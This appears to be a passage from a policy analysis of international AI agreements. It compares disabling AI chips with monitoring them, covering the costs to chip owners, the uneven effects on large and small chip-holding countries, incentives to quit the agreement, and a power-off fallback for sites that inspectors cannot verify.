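The loss from disabling chips until monitoring is ready depends on how long that takes. If it takes five years and chips last five years, the current stock will be nearly worthless by the time it can be turned back on. If engineers could fit a reliable monitoring system within six months, owners would lose only about a tenth of the chips' value. Estimates of how long monitoring will take therefore matter more to this plan than any detail of the switches or seals.

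The plan would also affect countries very differently. Suppose that country A has 5 million H100-equivalents and country B has 500,000. The table shows the loss of value at the same price and useful life as before:

| Rule | A's working chips | B's working chips | A's yearly loss | B's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips off | 0 | 0 | $31 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Half of each country's chips off | 2.5 million | 250,000 | $16 billion | $1.6 billion |
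| Same ceiling of 250,000 working chips | 250,000 | 250,000 | $30 billion | $1.6 billion |
| All chips on and monitored | 5 million | 500,000 | None | None |

In a full shutdown, A would lose ten times as much as B and its lead would temporarily disappear, so B would have more reason to accept. But A would still own ten times as many chips, and B would have to worry about A restarting them. Moving the chips or their essential parts abroad would reduce that danger, though A would then be trusting others with most of the world's hardware.

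A government with idle chips also has an incentive to leave the agreement, because it could restart them and recover both their commercial value and its ability to train large models. The chips lose about a fifth of their original value each year, so a government that expects the agreement to fail has reason to restart them early.

Scher and colleagues would require a state leaving the agreement to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to place its large clusters and chip-making equipment under approved control or make them permanently unusable. A state that wanted to restart its chips would therefore have to break the agreement rather than withdraw from it. They acknowledge that such barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions that followed.

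### Monitoring without disablement

Another position is that states and companies will never accept billions of dollars' worth of idle equipment, so an agreement should rely on monitoring alone. Nobody has tested this in a negotiation, but it is plausible, given that *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects resistance even to a one-off cost of 10%. Scher and colleagues also count on the right to keep using AI chips as an incentive for countries to join, and shutting everything down would remove that incentive.

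An agreement that began today would have to rely heavily on people, because the monitoring instruments are not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work the quickest methods to set up. A large project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. But a state could use a small, vetted team, and the number of people needed is likely to fall as AI does more of the engineering.

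Monitoring alone would also leave country A with ten times as much working hardware as B. Both would have to obey the same limit on training, but A could run far more copies of existing models. This matters more if those models can do AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues think checking for dangerous uses of an existing model is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. They found it somewhat reassuring that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence on their own, but this becomes less reassuring as models improve. Countries without chips would probably still prefer monitoring, since they could keep renting capacity abroad.

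Governments are less tempted to quit an agreement if their chips can keep earning money under monitoring. A government that leaves gains only the forbidden uses, and it loses the right to buy new chips from members. But if it does leave, its clusters are already connected, staffed and tested. A site with 100,000 H100s could break the training ban in less than three hours, so even a perfect monitoring system would give other states almost no time to respond.

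### Disablement as the fallback

Scher and colleagues combine the two approaches, applying the power-off rule only to halls whose use inspectors can't verify. This would give owners a strong reason to keep the monitors working. An idle site with 100,000 H100s would lose $1.7 million a day, which would soon exceed the cost of a good retrofit.

A mismatched hash, like a broken seal, can have an innocent cause, such as faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls for progressively deeper investigation until the parties can tell whether the cause was error or malice. Meanwhile, inspectors could have the owner switch off only the racks involved. Closing the whole site for every anomaly would be expensive and would encourage false accusations, while waiting for certainty could give a cheat time to finish.

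The fallback would be unequal in a different way, because the United States and China could each veto shutdown orders. The draft would also give inspectors less physical access to sites sensitive for national security. The largest military powers probably have the most of these sites, so inspectors might know least about the states most able to cheat.

A government that is ready to quit the agreement can defeat the fallback by removing the monitors and ignoring the order to switch off, much as Iran disconnected monitoring cameras in 2022. The fallback restrains it only if someone else can carry out the shutdown, or if it has already given up parts it needs for large training runs. The drafters mention stronger arrangements, such as mutual kill switches or placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, but leave them out of their text. Both would make quitting harder, but they raise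 the same sovereignty and security objections as any remote lock.

Whether a site is disabled first or monitored from the start could reasonably depend on its size. A hall with a few hundred chips can keep running under imperfect checks, because the computing that inspectors miss is too little to break the ban quickly unless many small halls work together. The largest connected clusters are better disabled first, since even a 1% monitoring error there could hide a forbidden run. Disabling them would still idle much of the world's AI hardware, because most of it is in relatively few large facilities. Splitting a large cluster into isolated groups, instead of switching it off, would preserve some of its value while engineers developed better monitors.
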